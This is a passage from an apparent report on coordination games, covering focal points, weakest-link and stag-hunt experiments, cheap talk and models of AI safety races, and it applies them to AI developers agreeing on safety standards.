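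Outsiders may then want to break up the players' coordination, which can be difficult. In *Collusion in private value ascending price auctions*, Sherstyuk found that bidders kept colluding without talking as long as they had enough to gain, even when each new bid had to beat the last. In *Tacit Collusion in Auctions and Conditions for its Facilitation and Prevention*, Li and Plott (2009) set up conditions to make collusion easy. It developed quickly and then survived several rule changes that should have weakened it. The only remedy that worked was to change the bidders' preferences, without announcing it, so that the items were no longer easy to divide.

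## Focal points and small conflicts of interest

Suppose two AI developers would be equally happy with either of two safety standards, provided that both follow the same one. Neither standard is payoff-dominant, and neither is risk-dominant, because each has a basin of attraction of 50%. If the developers have never dealt with each other, they have no precedent to follow. If each tossed a coin, they would match half the time. People usually do much better than that in such problems, because they use features of the options that don't affect anyone's payoff.

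### Schelling's questions

Thomas Schelling put several coordination problems to an informal sample of people and reported their answers in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He asked them to name heads or tails, with a prize if their partner named the same side. Thirty-six people chose heads and six chose tails. He also asked where and when they would go to meet somebody in New York City without having agreed on a place or time. A majority chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon.

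Schelling called such an option a *focal point*. Players expect one another to pick it because it stands out. It may be the first on a list, a round number, the only one of its kind or the one that everybody already knows. What stands out depends on who is choosing. Schelling's respondents, for example, lived in New Haven, Connecticut, and their trains to New York arrived at Grand Central. Developers might settle on a failure rate of 1% rather than 0.8%, or on whichever draft standard most of them read first.

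The usual measure of success is the *coordination index*, the probability that two people drawn at random from a group gave the same answer. If *N* people respond and *m* of them give a particular answer, then

index = the sum of *m*(*m* − 1) over all the answers, divided by *N*(*N* − 1).

For heads and tails this is (36 × 35 + 6 × 5)/(42 × 41), or 75%. An even split would have given 49%.

### Guessing step by step or looking for a rule

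Heads may come to mind first, but a player needs to know what the other will choose. One explanation adapts level-k theory, or the closely related *cognitive hierarchy theory*. In this version, level-0 players choose whatever catches their attention instead of choosing at random, so players at every higher level choose the same option.

Team reasoners instead look for a rule that would lead both players to the same choice if both followed it. If the options are three smiling faces and one sad face, "choose the odd one out" leads both players to the sad face, even though someone with no reason to match anybody may well avoid it. The rule "choose a smiling face" would still leave them with three options. According to Faillo and colleagues, labels with uniquely negative associations often work as focal points.

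Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues (2010), in *Explaining Focal Points*, used three tasks to distinguish step-by-step guessing from team reasoning. People choose any option they like in the *pick* task, guess what a picker chose in the *guess* task, and try to choose the same option as a partner in the *coordinate* task. Both theories predict a higher coordination index when people are trying to match than when they are just picking. But if people guess step by step, the most popular option should be the same in all three tasks, whereas team reasoners may converge on an option that few pickers chose.

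The researchers ran one experiment in Amsterdam and a similar one, with different labels, in Nottingham. The Amsterdam results strongly supported team reasoning, and the Nottingham results supported cognitive hierarchy theory.

Both experiments also included games about numbers. In a typical one, players chose among five options, four worth 10 and one worth 9, and earned the amount only if both chose the same option. The four 10s were hard to tell apart by their labels. A step-by-step reasoner chooses a 10, because it pays more than the 9 if the other player is choosing at random. A team reasoner compares rules for both players to follow. If both choose a 10, they match one time in four and earn 2.5 on average, but if both choose the 9, they are sure to earn 9.

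In Amsterdam, large majorities made the team reasoner's choice in games of this type. In Nottingham, people chose all the options about equally often, which fits neither theory, so Nottingham's support for cognitive hierarchy theory must have come from the labelled tasks. Bardsley and colleagues suspected that playing the labelled games had influenced people's choices in the number games. In Amsterdam the focal labels tended to be odd ones out, which may have prepared people to see the lone 9 as a solution. They did not test this, but if they were right, incidental experience can determine whether people notice a focal point.

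Later tests have not settled the matter. Bardsley and Ule (2017), in *Focal points revisited*, used games in which step-by-step reasoners would miss the best outcome for the pair, and their results favoured team reasoning. But in Ule's *Theories About Pure Social Coordination With Experimental Evidence from Slovenia* (2025), none of 24 students consistently chose as team reasoners would. A minority seemed to follow a simpler rule and picked the odd one out even when it paid badly. For example, if the options are worth 10, 10 and 1, a team reasoner picks a 10, which earns 5 on average if both players do so. Two players who follow the simpler rule both pick the 1 and are certain to earn 1. The sample is too small to show how common this rule is.

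Hargreaves Heap and colleagues (2014) found a more general problem for the step-by-step (level-k) theory. They had people play matching games, games in which players tried not to match, and hide-and-seek games, all with the same labels. No single assumption about which labels catch a level-0 player's eye could explain behavior in all three. According to Wolff (2017), Crawford replied that level-k theory should not be applied to coordination games at all, because they call for team reasoning instead. That would preserve the theory for other games but leave it unable to explain the coordination games this report covers.

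People don't always coordinate on an option that stands out. In *Failing to utilize potentially effective focal points* (Gneezy and Rottenstreich, 2024), players readily coordinated on an option of a different kind from the rest when none of the options was prominent, but not when some of the others were. An unusual draft standard might therefore attract everyone if its rivals were obscure, but fail to if some of them were famous.

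### When each player has a favourite

So far neither player has cared which option they match on. Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich gave players a reason to care in *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (2008). In one question, they asked people to imagine having to choose the same Chicago building as a stranger, either the Sears Tower or the AT&T Building across the street. In one version, both players would receive $100 for matching at either building. In the other, one player would receive $110 and the other $100, and the building they matched on would determine who got more.

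They also ran games for real money in which two players each chose X or Y and earned nothing unless they matched. X was the option that stood out.

| Both choose X (player 1, player 2) | Both choose Y (player 1, player 2) | Player 1s who chose X | Player 2s who chose X | Chance of matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5, $5 | $5, $5 | 76% | 76% | 64% |
| $5, $5.10 | $5.10, $5 | 78% | 28% | 38% |
| $5, $6 | $6, $5 | 33% | 61% | 46% |
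| $5, $10 | $10, $5 | 36% | 60% | 47% |

A ten-cent difference in payoffs pushed the matching rate below what coin tosses would achieve, though it hardly changes the incentives. With equal payoffs, player 1 should choose X if player 2 is more than 50% likely to choose it. The ten cents raises that threshold to 50.5%, and with $10 at stake it is still only 67%. Players who still expected three in four others to choose X would have done best to choose it too, in every version of the game. The unequal payoffs must therefore have changed what players expected of one another, or how they thought about the problem.

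Oddly, most players chose the option that was better for the other player when the payoff gap was ten cents, but the one that was better for themselves when it was a dollar or more. In both cases, the two players tended to choose different options.

Level-k theory can produce this pattern if level-0 players now lean towards their own favourite. Suppose a level-1 player thinks there is a 52% chance that the other player will choose that way. Giving in then earns $2.60 on average (0.52 × $5). The player gives in when the gap is ten cents, because insisting earns $2.45, but insists when the gap is a dollar, because insisting then earns $2.88. If both players reason like this, they mismatch in both games. The explanation works only if the assumed probability is between 50.5% and 54.5%, which is a narrow range. Team reasoning has a simpler problem, because X would still bring the players together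 and they would give up almost nothing by using it.

### Reading the players' reasons

Van Elten and Penczynski (2019), in *Coordination games with asymmetric payoffs*, repeated these games with 142 students in Mannheim and Heidelberg, using a design that revealed some of the students' reasoning. Each pair of students acted as one player. Before learning what their teammate thought, each student suggested a choice and wrote a message arguing for it. The computer later picked one of the two students' final decisions at random, so a persuasive message was the only way to influence the teammate's choice.

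In the X-Y game, the students often matched when the payoffs were equal but frequently failed to match when they were unequal. With equal payoffs, they mostly wrote about labels, and often about what would help both teams coordinate. One student chose X because it came first. With unequal payoffs, they mostly wrote about money and assumed that an unthinking opponent would go for the larger amount. In the game where the payoffs differed least, by four euro cents, one student wrote that "for 4ct one can also give in" and expected the other team to think the same. The student then recommended X, the option that paid their own team more.

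These messages are better evidence about reasoning than choices alone, though people may give their teammate a neater argument than the one they used. The messages also suggest that each theory is right for different games. If so, the useful question is what makes people switch from one way of reasoning to the other, not which theory describes people in general.

Raising the stakes doesn't seem to restore the focal point's effect. Parravano and Poulsen (2015) found that larger payoffs made players coordinate more on the salient label when the payoffs were equal, but not when they were unequal. This makes it hard to attribute the failures to students putting in little thought because only a few dollars were at stake.

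### Unequal pay and conflicting preferences

In the X-Y games with unequal payoffs, one player always earns more than the other, and the players also disagree about which option is better. Either could be the obstacle to coordination. *The pizza night game* (Isoni, Sugden and Zheng, 2020) separates the two with a story about a couple who must meet at one of two pizzerias without talking. The wife enjoys pizza more than her husband does, but neither cares which pizzeria they go to, so their payoffs are unequal but they have nothing to disagree about.

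In the experiment, 200 students in England saw an on-screen table with two discs on it and a player at each end. Both players privately claimed discs. If they claimed different ones, each earned what their disc was worth to them, and if they claimed the same one, both earned nothing. Each disc lay closer to a different player, so "take the nearer disc" was the natural focal point. The last column below gives the chance of matching, calculated from the shares, for players who claimed exactly one disc.

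| Payoffs | Players who took the nearer disc | Chance of matching |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 94% | 89% |
| Unequal, but neither player prefers either disc | 93% of the better-paid, 88% of the worse-paid | 83% |
| Unequal, and both players prefer the same disc | 57% if it was nearer to them, 70% if it was farther away | 53% |

Unequal pay did little harm to coordination, but conflicts of interest did a great deal. Some of that harm again came from players giving in. When the disc nearer to them was the more valuable one, 43% of players left it for the other player, even though the other player had usually left it for them.

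The effect of conflicting interests also depends on the setting, and the very low matching rates in the X-Y games are not inevitable. Faillo and colleagues describe earlier bargaining games of this kind in which players with conflicting interests still matched more often than chance, though less often than players without them. For safety standards, a small developer that would pay more than a large one under every possible standard may be less of an obstacle than two developers of equal size that each want a different version.

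### Choosing the equal option

If players disagree about which option is best, an option that treats them equally might stand out. In Schelling's example, two people each claim part of $100 without talking, and get what they claimed if the claims total no more than $100. Any division of the $100 is an equilibrium, and one player's gain is the other's loss, but almost everyone he asked claimed $50.

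In *Does Payoff Equity Facilitate Coordination?*, López-Pérez, Pintér and Kiss (2013) turned payoff equity into a selection principle, which predicts that players will reach the equilibrium with the smallest gap between the highest and lowest payoff. They tested it on 126 students in Madrid, who each played six games with two choices. In one game, the players could reach an equilibrium that paid 75 and 140 points or one that paid 110 each, and the principle predicts the second.

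Equity explained significantly more choices than any theory that made a different prediction in five of the six games. But risk dominance selects the same equilibrium in four of the six, so only two games can be used to distinguish equity from risk dominance. Equity did well in one of these and badly in the other, where one equilibrium paid 90 and 100 and another paid 40 each. Most players in that game did not give up more than half their earnings to be equal.

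Another of the six shows the same difficulty. One equilibrium paid the players 110 and 100, and the other paid them 90 each. Isoni and colleagues report that 35% of pairs reached the equal equilibrium and only 16% the better-paid one. But the choice that led to equal payoffs also guaranteed 90 points whatever the other player did, so caution would explain the result just as well. When they removed this safe choice by making every mismatch worth nothing, about 80% to 90% of players aimed for the equilibrium that left one player better off and the other no worse off, even if it was less equal.

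Equality therefore seems to work best as a tie-breaker. That fits Faillo and colleagues' finding that more equal payoffs encourage collective reasoning. They also found that people reasoned this way less readily when each alternative, taken separately, was at least as good for both players as the option it leads to, and better for one.

### Two companies and one test threshold

Suppose two companies want a common threshold for releasing AI models, based on how often a model refuses harmful requests. Company A's models refuse 99% of plainly harmful requests and 91% of disguised ones. Company B's models refuse 96% of both. One threshold is 98% for plainly harmful requests and 90% for disguised ones, which only A's models pass. The other is 95% for both, which only B's models pass. Each company gets a payoff of 6 if they agree on a threshold, minus 1 if it has to retrain its models to meet the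 other company's threshold. If they don't agree, both get 0.

These are the payoffs of the $5 and $6 game. Each company would much rather adopt the other's threshold than have the two differ, and A should adopt B's if it thinks B is more than 55% likely to stick to it. If neither company had a favourite, both might choose 95% because it is the only round number. But A knows that B prefers 95%, and may wonder whether B will insist on it or give way to avoid a deadlock. If both companies insist or both give way, their thresholds will differ. Players with these payoffs matched 46% of the time.

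A compromise threshold of 97% and 93% might do better. Neither company's models pass it, but both come close. If each could meet it for half the cost of full retraining, both would get 5.5, and neither would have to work out who should give in. If meeting it cost each of them the full 1, both would get 5, and either of the original thresholds would be better for one company and no worse for the other. Faillo and colleagues' results suggest that players are less likely to coordinate on a compromise like this second one. Even with the cheaper compromise, each company would have to think of 97% and 93% for itself and expect the other to think of the same two numbers, whereas the students in the laboratory games saw every option on the screen.

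## Changes that move groups to the better equilibrium

A group that has settled on low effort can't leave it one member at a time, because anyone who raises their effort alone loses money. Several members have to move together, so each needs a reason to expect that the others will. Experimenters have tried to supply that reason through messages or, without messages, by changing the payoffs, the size of the group or the choice of partners.

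### Paying more for high effort

Brandts and Cooper (2004), in *A Change Would Do You Good*, first let groups fail and then raised the reward for success. Groups of four played 30 rounds of a weakest-link game about a company. Each player chose to work hard for 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40 hours and earned

200 − 5 × (own effort) + *B* × (lowest effort in the group),

where *B* is a bonus rate. It was 6 for the first ten rounds, which makes effort a poor bet. A player who moves from 0 to 10 loses 50 if anyone else stays at 0, and gains only 10 if everyone moves. The move pays only if each of the other three is at least 94% likely to make it too. By the tenth round most groups were at a minimum of zero.

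The experimenters then raised the bonus to 8, 10 or 14. At 14, the same move loses 50 or gains 90, so the required confidence falls to 71%. Ten rounds later, minimum effort averaged about 23 in the 38 groups that had been at zero when the bonus rose (Brandts, 2009, *Overcoming Coordination Failure in Firms and Organizations*). Larger increases did not help more, and the groups with the largest bonus ended lowest.

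The payoffs alone don't explain this recovery. With four players, the potential favours the lowest effort unless the bonus is above 20, so it predicts no improvement at any of the rates tried. Brandts and Cooper think the bonus worked mainly as a signal. Most players probably knew already that they would all gain from high effort, but they had no common moment to start. In all 38 groups, at least one player raised their effort by 20 hours or more as soon as the bonus rose. The minimum in round 20 averaged 16 in groups with one such player and 30 in groups where all four did so. Money still mattered, since merely restarting the game did not bring groups out of failure. Brandts also reports that recovery was much less likely when players saw only the minimum effort rather than everyone's effort.

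In some groups the experimenters later cut the bonus again. Brandts and Cooper write that such cuts had little effect, which is true of a cut from 14 to 10, after which average minimum effort even rose. Ten groups faced a harder test, a cut from 14 back to 6. Eight of them had raised their minimum effort above zero before the cut. Four of these kept or regained their level, and the other four fell. After a first drop in effort, groups recovered if the remaining members held their effort steady and declined if others lowered theirs too. A temporary reward can therefore have a lasting effect, but in this small test it did so only about half the time.

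### Starting small

Pairs usually do well in the weakest-link game and large groups do badly, so Weber began with pairs and enlarged them. In each session, 12 students received a schedule of when each would join. Two played at first, and the others joined, almost always one at a time, until all 12 were playing. In nine sessions, the newcomers had watched the group's minimum in every earlier round. In three sessions, they had waited in another room and didn't know the earlier minimums. Five more groups played with all 12 members from the start.

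All five groups that started large fell to effort 1, and so did all three groups whose newcomers had not seen the record. Of the nine groups with informed newcomers, three kept a minimum of 7 until they had 12 members and for at least two rounds afterwards. One held at 5, another held at 3, and the other four fell to 1. When each session is counted as one observation, the advantage over groups that started large is only weakly significant.

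Newcomers who have seen the record know what to expect of the group, and the existing members know that the newcomers know this. Without the record, at least six of the ten newcomers in each session chose less than 7 in their first round. Growth was risky even with the record, and about 70% of all falls in the minimum came in a round when somebody joined. In one session the players began to expect the minimum to fall by one whenever the group grew, and some lowered their effort in advance.

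The right pace is not obvious to managers. In a further experiment, Weber let four participants act as managers and decide how fast to add members, and all four went too fast. Two of them started again more slowly and reached 12 members with minimums of 6 and 7. Gradual growth does not help a group that is already large and stuck in a worse equilibrium.

### Choosing partners

Riedl, Rohde and Strobel (2011), in *Efficient Coordination in Weakest-Link Games*, let players decide whom to interact with. The experiment used the 1990 payoffs, in points rather than cents, with groups of 8 and 24 that played for 30 rounds. In the ordinary version, everyone's earnings depended on the whole group. In the other version, players chose an effort and marked the partners they wanted, and two players interacted only if each had marked the other. Each player's earnings then depended on the lowest effort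 among their partners and rose with the number of partners, so someone who interacted with half of the others earned half the usual amount.

Suppose you and six others in a group of eight choose 7, and the last player chooses 1. If you interact with everybody, you earn 10. If you leave out the low player, you earn six sevenths of 130, or about 111. The low player would normally be sure of 70, but earns nothing if nobody will interact with them. Partner choice therefore protects players who risk high effort, and low effort no longer guarantees a payoff.

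When players could choose their partners, groups of eight and groups of 24 both quickly reached the best equilibrium, in which everybody chose 7 and interacted with everybody else. Without partner choice, groups of eight sometimes coordinated well, but groups of 24 never did. In early rounds with partner choice, players who chose high effort excluded those who chose low effort. The excluded players then raised their effort, and by the end nobody was excluded. Contribution-based grouping has a similar effect, but a computer sorts the players.

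The result is surprising because partner choice adds many equilibria. For example, a group could split into cliques that each settle on a different effort. The journal version, *Efficient coordination in weakest link games* (2016), reports that partner choice helped even when exclusion did not materially affect the excluded player, so lost earnings do not fully explain the result. Partner choice may also help because careful players can protect themselves, or because people dislike being left out.

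In *Efficient Large-Size Coordination via Voluntary Group Formation*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2017) let players leave a group or merge with another. They also made larger groups more profitable to give players a reason to join. Large groups with efficient outcomes formed in most communities, and players who had doubts at first eventually changed their minds.

All these designs assume that a careful player can escape the consequences of another player's carelessness by not dealing with that player. A company can refuse to share data with a careless AI developer, but if that developer caused a large enough accident, the company could suffer anyway.

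### Competing with other groups

According to Riedl and colleagues, Bornstein, Gneezy and Nagel (2002) found that groups were more likely to reach the better equilibria when they competed with one another. Competition can make low effort less safe. If only the group with the higher minimum effort gets paid, a group with a minimum of 1 loses to any group with a minimum of 2, so low effort no longer guarantees a payoff. Each member still depends on whoever makes the least effort, but has less to lose by choosing a higher effort.

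### Selling places in the game

An auction can change players' expectations without any messages. In the median game described earlier, everyone earns $1.20 if the whole group chooses 6 and $1.30 if it chooses 7. Someone who pays $1.25 for a place can profit only if the group ends at 7. Each buyer knows that the others paid the same price and can infer that they are aiming for 7.

Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1993) auctioned places in a median game and found that groups then coordinated on the best equilibrium. Sherstyuk, Karmanskaya and Teslia (2016), in *Bidding with money or action plans?*, point out that in theory buyers bid the price up to the full value of the outcome they expect. The group then plays the best equilibrium, but the seller of the places gets the whole gain. In theory a low price followed by low effort is equally possible, so the success of the 1993 groups depended on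 how people bid and was not guaranteed by the rules.

Auctions have worked less well in the weakest-link game, where one buyer with different expectations is enough to spoil the result. Sherstyuk and colleagues found that players who bought their places chose higher efforts than players who won them in a lottery, but the buyers often paid too much and lost money. The same paper describes work by Fan and Kwasnica, who found that the auction price accurately predicted how well a group would coordinate but did not bring about the best equilibrium.

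Sherstyuk and colleagues also had players bid with promises of effort instead of money, with places going to those who promised most. When the promises were binding, groups consistently reached the best outcome. When players could revise their promises afterwards, only some groups reached it. The idea came from Russia's 2012 allocation of mobile-network licences, in which companies had to commit to future investment. A government could in principle license AI developers in the same way, but the benefit would depend on its power to enforce the promises.

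### Why costless talk can be believable

Economists call promises that nobody can enforce *cheap talk*. Players can ignore them, so every equilibrium of the game without messages is still an equilibrium when messages are allowed. In practice, though, they often help a great deal. Cooper and colleagues added announcements to their stag hunt with payoffs of 1,000, 800 and 0. Devetag and Ortmann report that coordination failure was still significant when one player in each pair made an announcement, and disappeared when both did. If only Ann says that she will take the risk, she still doesn't know whether Bob believed her, but if both say it, each has some reassurance.

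Two properties make such an announcement believable. It is *self-committing* if the speaker would want to carry it out once the listener believed it. This is true of "I will take the risk" in any stag hunt, because the risky choice is best against a partner who makes it too. The game theorist Robert Aumann argued in 1990 that an announcement must also be *self-signalling*, meaning that the speaker wants the listener to believe it only if it is true.

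Suppose Ann secretly plans to play safe. If the safe choice pays 800 whatever Bob does, she gains nothing by persuading him to take the risk, so she has no motive to lie. If it instead pays 900 when Bob takes the risk and 700 when he plays safe, she gains 200 by persuading him. She would then announce the risky choice whatever she planned, so Bob has reason to discount her message. This may be why messages helped so little when Clark and colleagues tested this second version. However, Blume and Ortmann (2007), in *The effects of costless pre-play communication*, note that Charness found a stronger effect of messages in similar games with a somewhat different design.

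An AI developer that plans to ignore a safety standard may still want its rivals to follow it, in which case its promise to comply would be weak evidence of its plans. The same doubt can arise in any talks between AI companies or among language-model agents. A record of past behaviour can help. According to Devetag and Ortmann, Duffy and Feltovich found that players were mostly honest to begin with, and that the possibility of being caught in a lie improved coordination further.

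### Messages in groups of nine

Blume and Ortmann tested cheap talk in the median and weakest-link games of Van Huyck and colleagues, with 252 students in groups of nine. In some groups, every player sent a number from 1 to 7 before each of the eight rounds to indicate what they planned to choose, and everyone saw how many people had sent each number. Other groups played without messages.

| | Sessions that ended with most players at 7 | Average earnings per player |
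|---|---|---|
| **Median game, no messages** | 2 of 8 | $8.76 |
| **Median game, messages** | 7 of 8 | $9.75 |
| **Weakest-link game, no messages** | 0 of 4 | $4.44 |
| **Weakest-link game, messages** | 6 of 8 | $7.60 |

The first column overstates the weakest-link groups' success, because a majority choosing 7 doesn't help anyone if one player chooses 1. Eight perfect rounds would have earned each player $10.40, and only one of the eight weakest-link groups with messages achieved that. Messages also carried a risk. In the worst weakest-link session with messages, players averaged $3.90, less than in any session without messages and less than the $5.60 they could have earned by always choosing 1.

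In the median game, messages raised the share of players who began at 7 from 29% to 54%. In the weakest-link game, about 80% began at 7 with or without messages, but messages kept choices in many groups from falling later. Without messages, one player choosing 1 in the first round was enough to start the decline in three of the four sessions.

The weakest-link game also gives players more reason to exaggerate. A player who plans to choose 4 loses nothing if the others choose 7, so they may as well announce 7. In the median game, the same player earns $1.05 if the median is 5 but only $0.85 if it is 7, so they have a reason not to push the group too high. Most players told the truth anyway. In the first round of the weakest-link game, 86% of those who announced 7 chose it. But if all eight other players announce 7 and each is 86% likely to choose it, the chance that all eight do is only about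 30%. In the sessions where coordination failed, many players announced 7 and then chose a lower number, and eventually the announcements no longer reassured anyone.

### One person speaking for the group

A single leader avoids the confusion of nine different proposals, but the other members still have to follow. Dong, Montero and Possajennikov (2015), in *Communication, Leadership and Coordination Failure*, tested whether they would, using payoffs that Brandts and Cooper had chosen to make groups fail. In some groups a randomly chosen leader suggested an effort level, while in others the leader chose first and everyone saw the choice.

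Neither kind of leader brought groups out of an established failure for long. Only about 30% to 40% of groups with no such history kept their minimum effort from falling to the lowest level. Dong and colleagues also asked followers how they would respond to every possible suggestion or choice by the leader. A sizeable minority would have chosen the lowest effort in every case, and one such person is enough to keep a group's minimum at the lowest level whatever the leader does.

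Leaders seem to do better when they can explain themselves as well as offer money. In a second experiment that Brandts describes, one player acted as the manager of a failing group, set the bonus and, in some versions, wrote freely to the four workers. Minimum effort was higher when managers could write, and higher still when the workers could write back. Among managers who could write, the more profitable half paid almost the same bonuses in the first five rounds as the less profitable half, but their messages contained about twice as much relevant content. Asking for a specific level of effort and pointing out that everyone would gain seemed to work best.

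Brandts concludes that managers' messages matter more than the bonuses they pay. The experimenters decided which managers could send messages, so the finding that communication helps is well supported. The comparison with bonuses is weaker because managers chose their own words, and those who wrote better messages may have been better managers in other ways. The study also measured success by the manager's profit after deducting bonuses.

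### Advice that everyone has heard

Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit's *Credible Assignments and Performance Bonuses in the Minimum Effort Coordination Game* describes an experiment by Chaudhuri, Schotter and Sopher in which groups of eight played the weakest-link game for ten rounds. Each member then wrote advice to a successor in the next group. Members also received an amount equal to their successor's earnings, so they had good reason to give useful advice.

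The advice led later groups to the best equilibrium only when every member received all of it and the experimenter also read it aloud. With written advice alone, a player who has read "choose 7" can't be sure that the others have read it too, or that they think everyone else has. Hearing it read aloud together in the same room removes much of that doubt.

Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit tested a recommendation from the experimenter to choose the highest effort. In groups that stayed together, it solved the coordination problem only if someone read it aloud. When the groups changed between rounds, players reached the best equilibrium only if everybody heard the recommendation and they also received a bonus for success.

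### Which changes helped most, and for how long

The experiments on partner choice and on messages in groups of nine both used the 1990 weakest-link payoffs, so their results are roughly comparable. With these payoffs, a group that moves from effort 1 to effort 7 raises its earnings by 86%. Riedl and colleagues put the gain from partner choice at about 50%. The gain from messages in Blume and Ortmann's sessions was 71%, but this overstates the benefit, because their groups without messages played only eight rounds and lost a lot of money on high efforts at the beginning. Effort levels are more informative. Partner choice brought even groups of 24 to effort 7, while only one of eight groups with messages stayed there throughout. Three of the nine groups that Weber enlarged with informed newcomers reached full size at effort 7.

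We know less about whether the gains last once the help ends. Players in the partner-choice and message experiments could exclude others or announce their plans in every round, so the results don't show how they would have done after losing that option. In Weber's experiment, the help ended when the last newcomer joined, with only four or five rounds left. In four of the five groups that had stayed above effort 1, the minimum effort fell in the last round or two.

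## Which game AI developers are playing

Messages and gradual growth help players reach an equilibrium that the game already has. They can't secure a common safety standard if a developer would drop it even when all its rivals followed it.

### A model with two developers

Two developers each decide whether to adopt a standard. If both adopt it, each gets a benefit *b*, such as fewer accidents and more public trust, at a cost *c*. If only one adopts it, that developer bears the cost without the benefit and also loses *d*, because customers and staff move to its rival. The rival gains *a*. The table shows a developer's payoffs for *b* = 10, *c* = 2, *d* = 4 and *a* = 3.

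| | The rival adopts | The rival does not adopt |
|---|---|---|
| **You adopt** | *b* − *c* = 8 | −*c* − *d* = −6 |
| **You do not adopt** | *a* = 3 | 0 |

This is a stag hunt. If the rival adopts with probability *p*, adopting earns 8*p* − 6(1 − *p*) on average and not adopting earns 3*p*. Adopting is better when *p* is above 6/11, or about 55%. In general, the condition is

*p* > (*c* + *d*)/(*b* + *d* − *a*).

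With five developers and a benefit that arises only if all of them adopt, one holdout leaves each adopter with −6. For adopting to be the better choice, the chance that all four rivals adopt must be above 6/11. If they decide independently, each must be about 86% likely to adopt (0.86⁴ is about 0.55). Adopting would require less trust if the standard still did some good with one developer missing.

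Nobody has measured these payoffs for real developers, so it is more useful to see how the answer changes with them.

| Change to the payoffs | Required chance, one rival | Required chance for each of four rivals |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 55% | 86% |
| **The standard costs half as much (*c* = 1)** | 45% | 82% |
| **Adopting alone is more harmful (*d* = 8)** | 67% | 90% |
| **The only non-adopter gains more (*a* = 6)** | 75% | 93% |
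| **The shared benefit is larger (*b* = 20)** | 29% | 73% |
| **The only non-adopter gains much more (*a* = 9)** | Adopting never pays | Adopting never pays |

The last row is a prisoner's dilemma, which arises whenever *a* exceeds *b* − *c*, which is 8 here. A penalty can turn it back into a coordination game. If *a* is 9 and a regulator fines every non-adopter 2, a lone non-adopter earns 7, less than the 8 it would earn by adopting. Adopting is then worthwhile if a single rival is at least 80% likely to adopt. With a fine above 6, adopting is better whatever the rival does.

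Such penalties may explain why drug companies, which also gain from being first, don't usually compete by cutting safety. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) suggest in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that regulation, liability and customers already make unsafe products expensive in established industries.

### Why published models disagree

Askell and colleagues use a more general version of the table above and don't commit to one game. They list five things that make cooperation more attractive: trust, a larger gain from cooperating together, a smaller loss from cooperating alone, a smaller gain from exploiting others, and a larger loss if everybody defects. They point out that every change that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt, but the reverse isn't true. A government that can't tell which game developers are playing is therefore safer changing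 the payoffs than relying on trust alone.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) assumes that the first team to build a very powerful AI wins everything. Each of *n* teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its project succeeds with probability *s*, and otherwise causes a disaster that leaves every team with nothing. If the project succeeds, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − *e*, where *e* measures how much the teams mind losing to each other.

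Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth *se* more to it than losing. But it also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the one case in *n* in which it wins. The gain, ε*se*/μ, equals the loss, ε/*n*, when

*s* = μ/(*en*),

or the teams choose full safety if this is above 1. With μ and *e* both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and five teams choose 0.2, so the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 80%. This race has only one symmetric equilibrium, which leaves the teams no safer one to reach by trusting each other. They become safer if the payoffs change. Halving *e* in the two-team race, for example, leads both teams to choose full safety.

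In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) make the game depend on the level of risk. Unsafe developers work *v* times as fast as safe ones but lose everything with probability *r*. In a short race, the final prize matters far more than earnings along the way. Two safe developers each expect half the prize. Two unsafe ones finish *v* times sooner, but each keeps its half only with probability 1 − *r*. Per unit of time, two safe developers therefore do better than two unsafe ones if *v*(1 − *r*) is below 1.

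An unsafe developer with a safe rival takes the whole prize, so it earns 2*v*(1 − *r*) times what it would have earned by being safe. Both developers being safe is an equilibrium only if this multiple is below 1. For *v* = 1.5, these payoffs divide risk into four ranges.

| Risk to an unsafe developer | Game |
|---|---|
| **Below 33%** | Being unsafe is always the better choice, and both developers gain if both are unsafe |
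| **33% to 67%** | Prisoner's dilemma |
| **67% to 78%** | Stag hunt in which being unsafe is risk-dominant |
| **Above 78%** | Stag hunt in which being safe is risk-dominant |

Han and colleagues assume that developers copy whoever is doing better, which leads to common safety only in the last range. They call everything from 33% to 78% a "dilemma zone" and recommend regulation there. But between 67% and 78%, a credible assurance from the rival would be enough. The zone grows when more teams take part, because it becomes likelier that at least one of them will be unsafe and win. (In the lowest range, only the developers' own earnings count as a gain. An accident that hurt other people could make safety the better outcome for society.)

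Models of races between countries differ even more sharply. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes the race as a prisoner's dilemma in which each country values its own capability minus ψ times its rival's. Safety work slows capability and the formula gives no weight to safety, so a country that pauses alone always loses by this measure. If ψ is below 1, the formula implies that both countries gain when both race equally, so the dilemma depends on a danger that the formula leaves out. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) counts that danger as a harm to the country that races. It concludes that a race to superintelligence is a "trust dilemma", another name for a stag hunt.

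### When racing and restraint are both stable

A newer model produces either game from the same assumptions. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, from a stop to a maximum speed of 1. Safety knowledge advances at a slower, fixed speed *g*. Whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety knowledge, a disaster may occur that permanently ends both firms' profits. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at the lower rate β with its rival's.

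If both firms race instead of keeping pace with safety, each firm's profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β). When the risk of disaster per unit of time is below this figure, both earn more by racing, and restraint can't last. A firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up more growth, (1 − *g*)α. Constant racing therefore remains an equilibrium until the risk exceeds this higher figure. Between the two, racing and restraint are both equilibria. (Because the risk can grow as the firms get further ahead of safety, Fudenberg and Koh convert it into the constant risk that would be equally costly to them.)

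In one example, the limits are 0.5 and 1, and the risk is 0.9. If the firms start even, each firm's future profits are worth about 16% more when both show restraint than when both race. But a firm that slows down alone loses money. This is the same trust problem as in the developer model, in a game where the firms can keep responding to each other.

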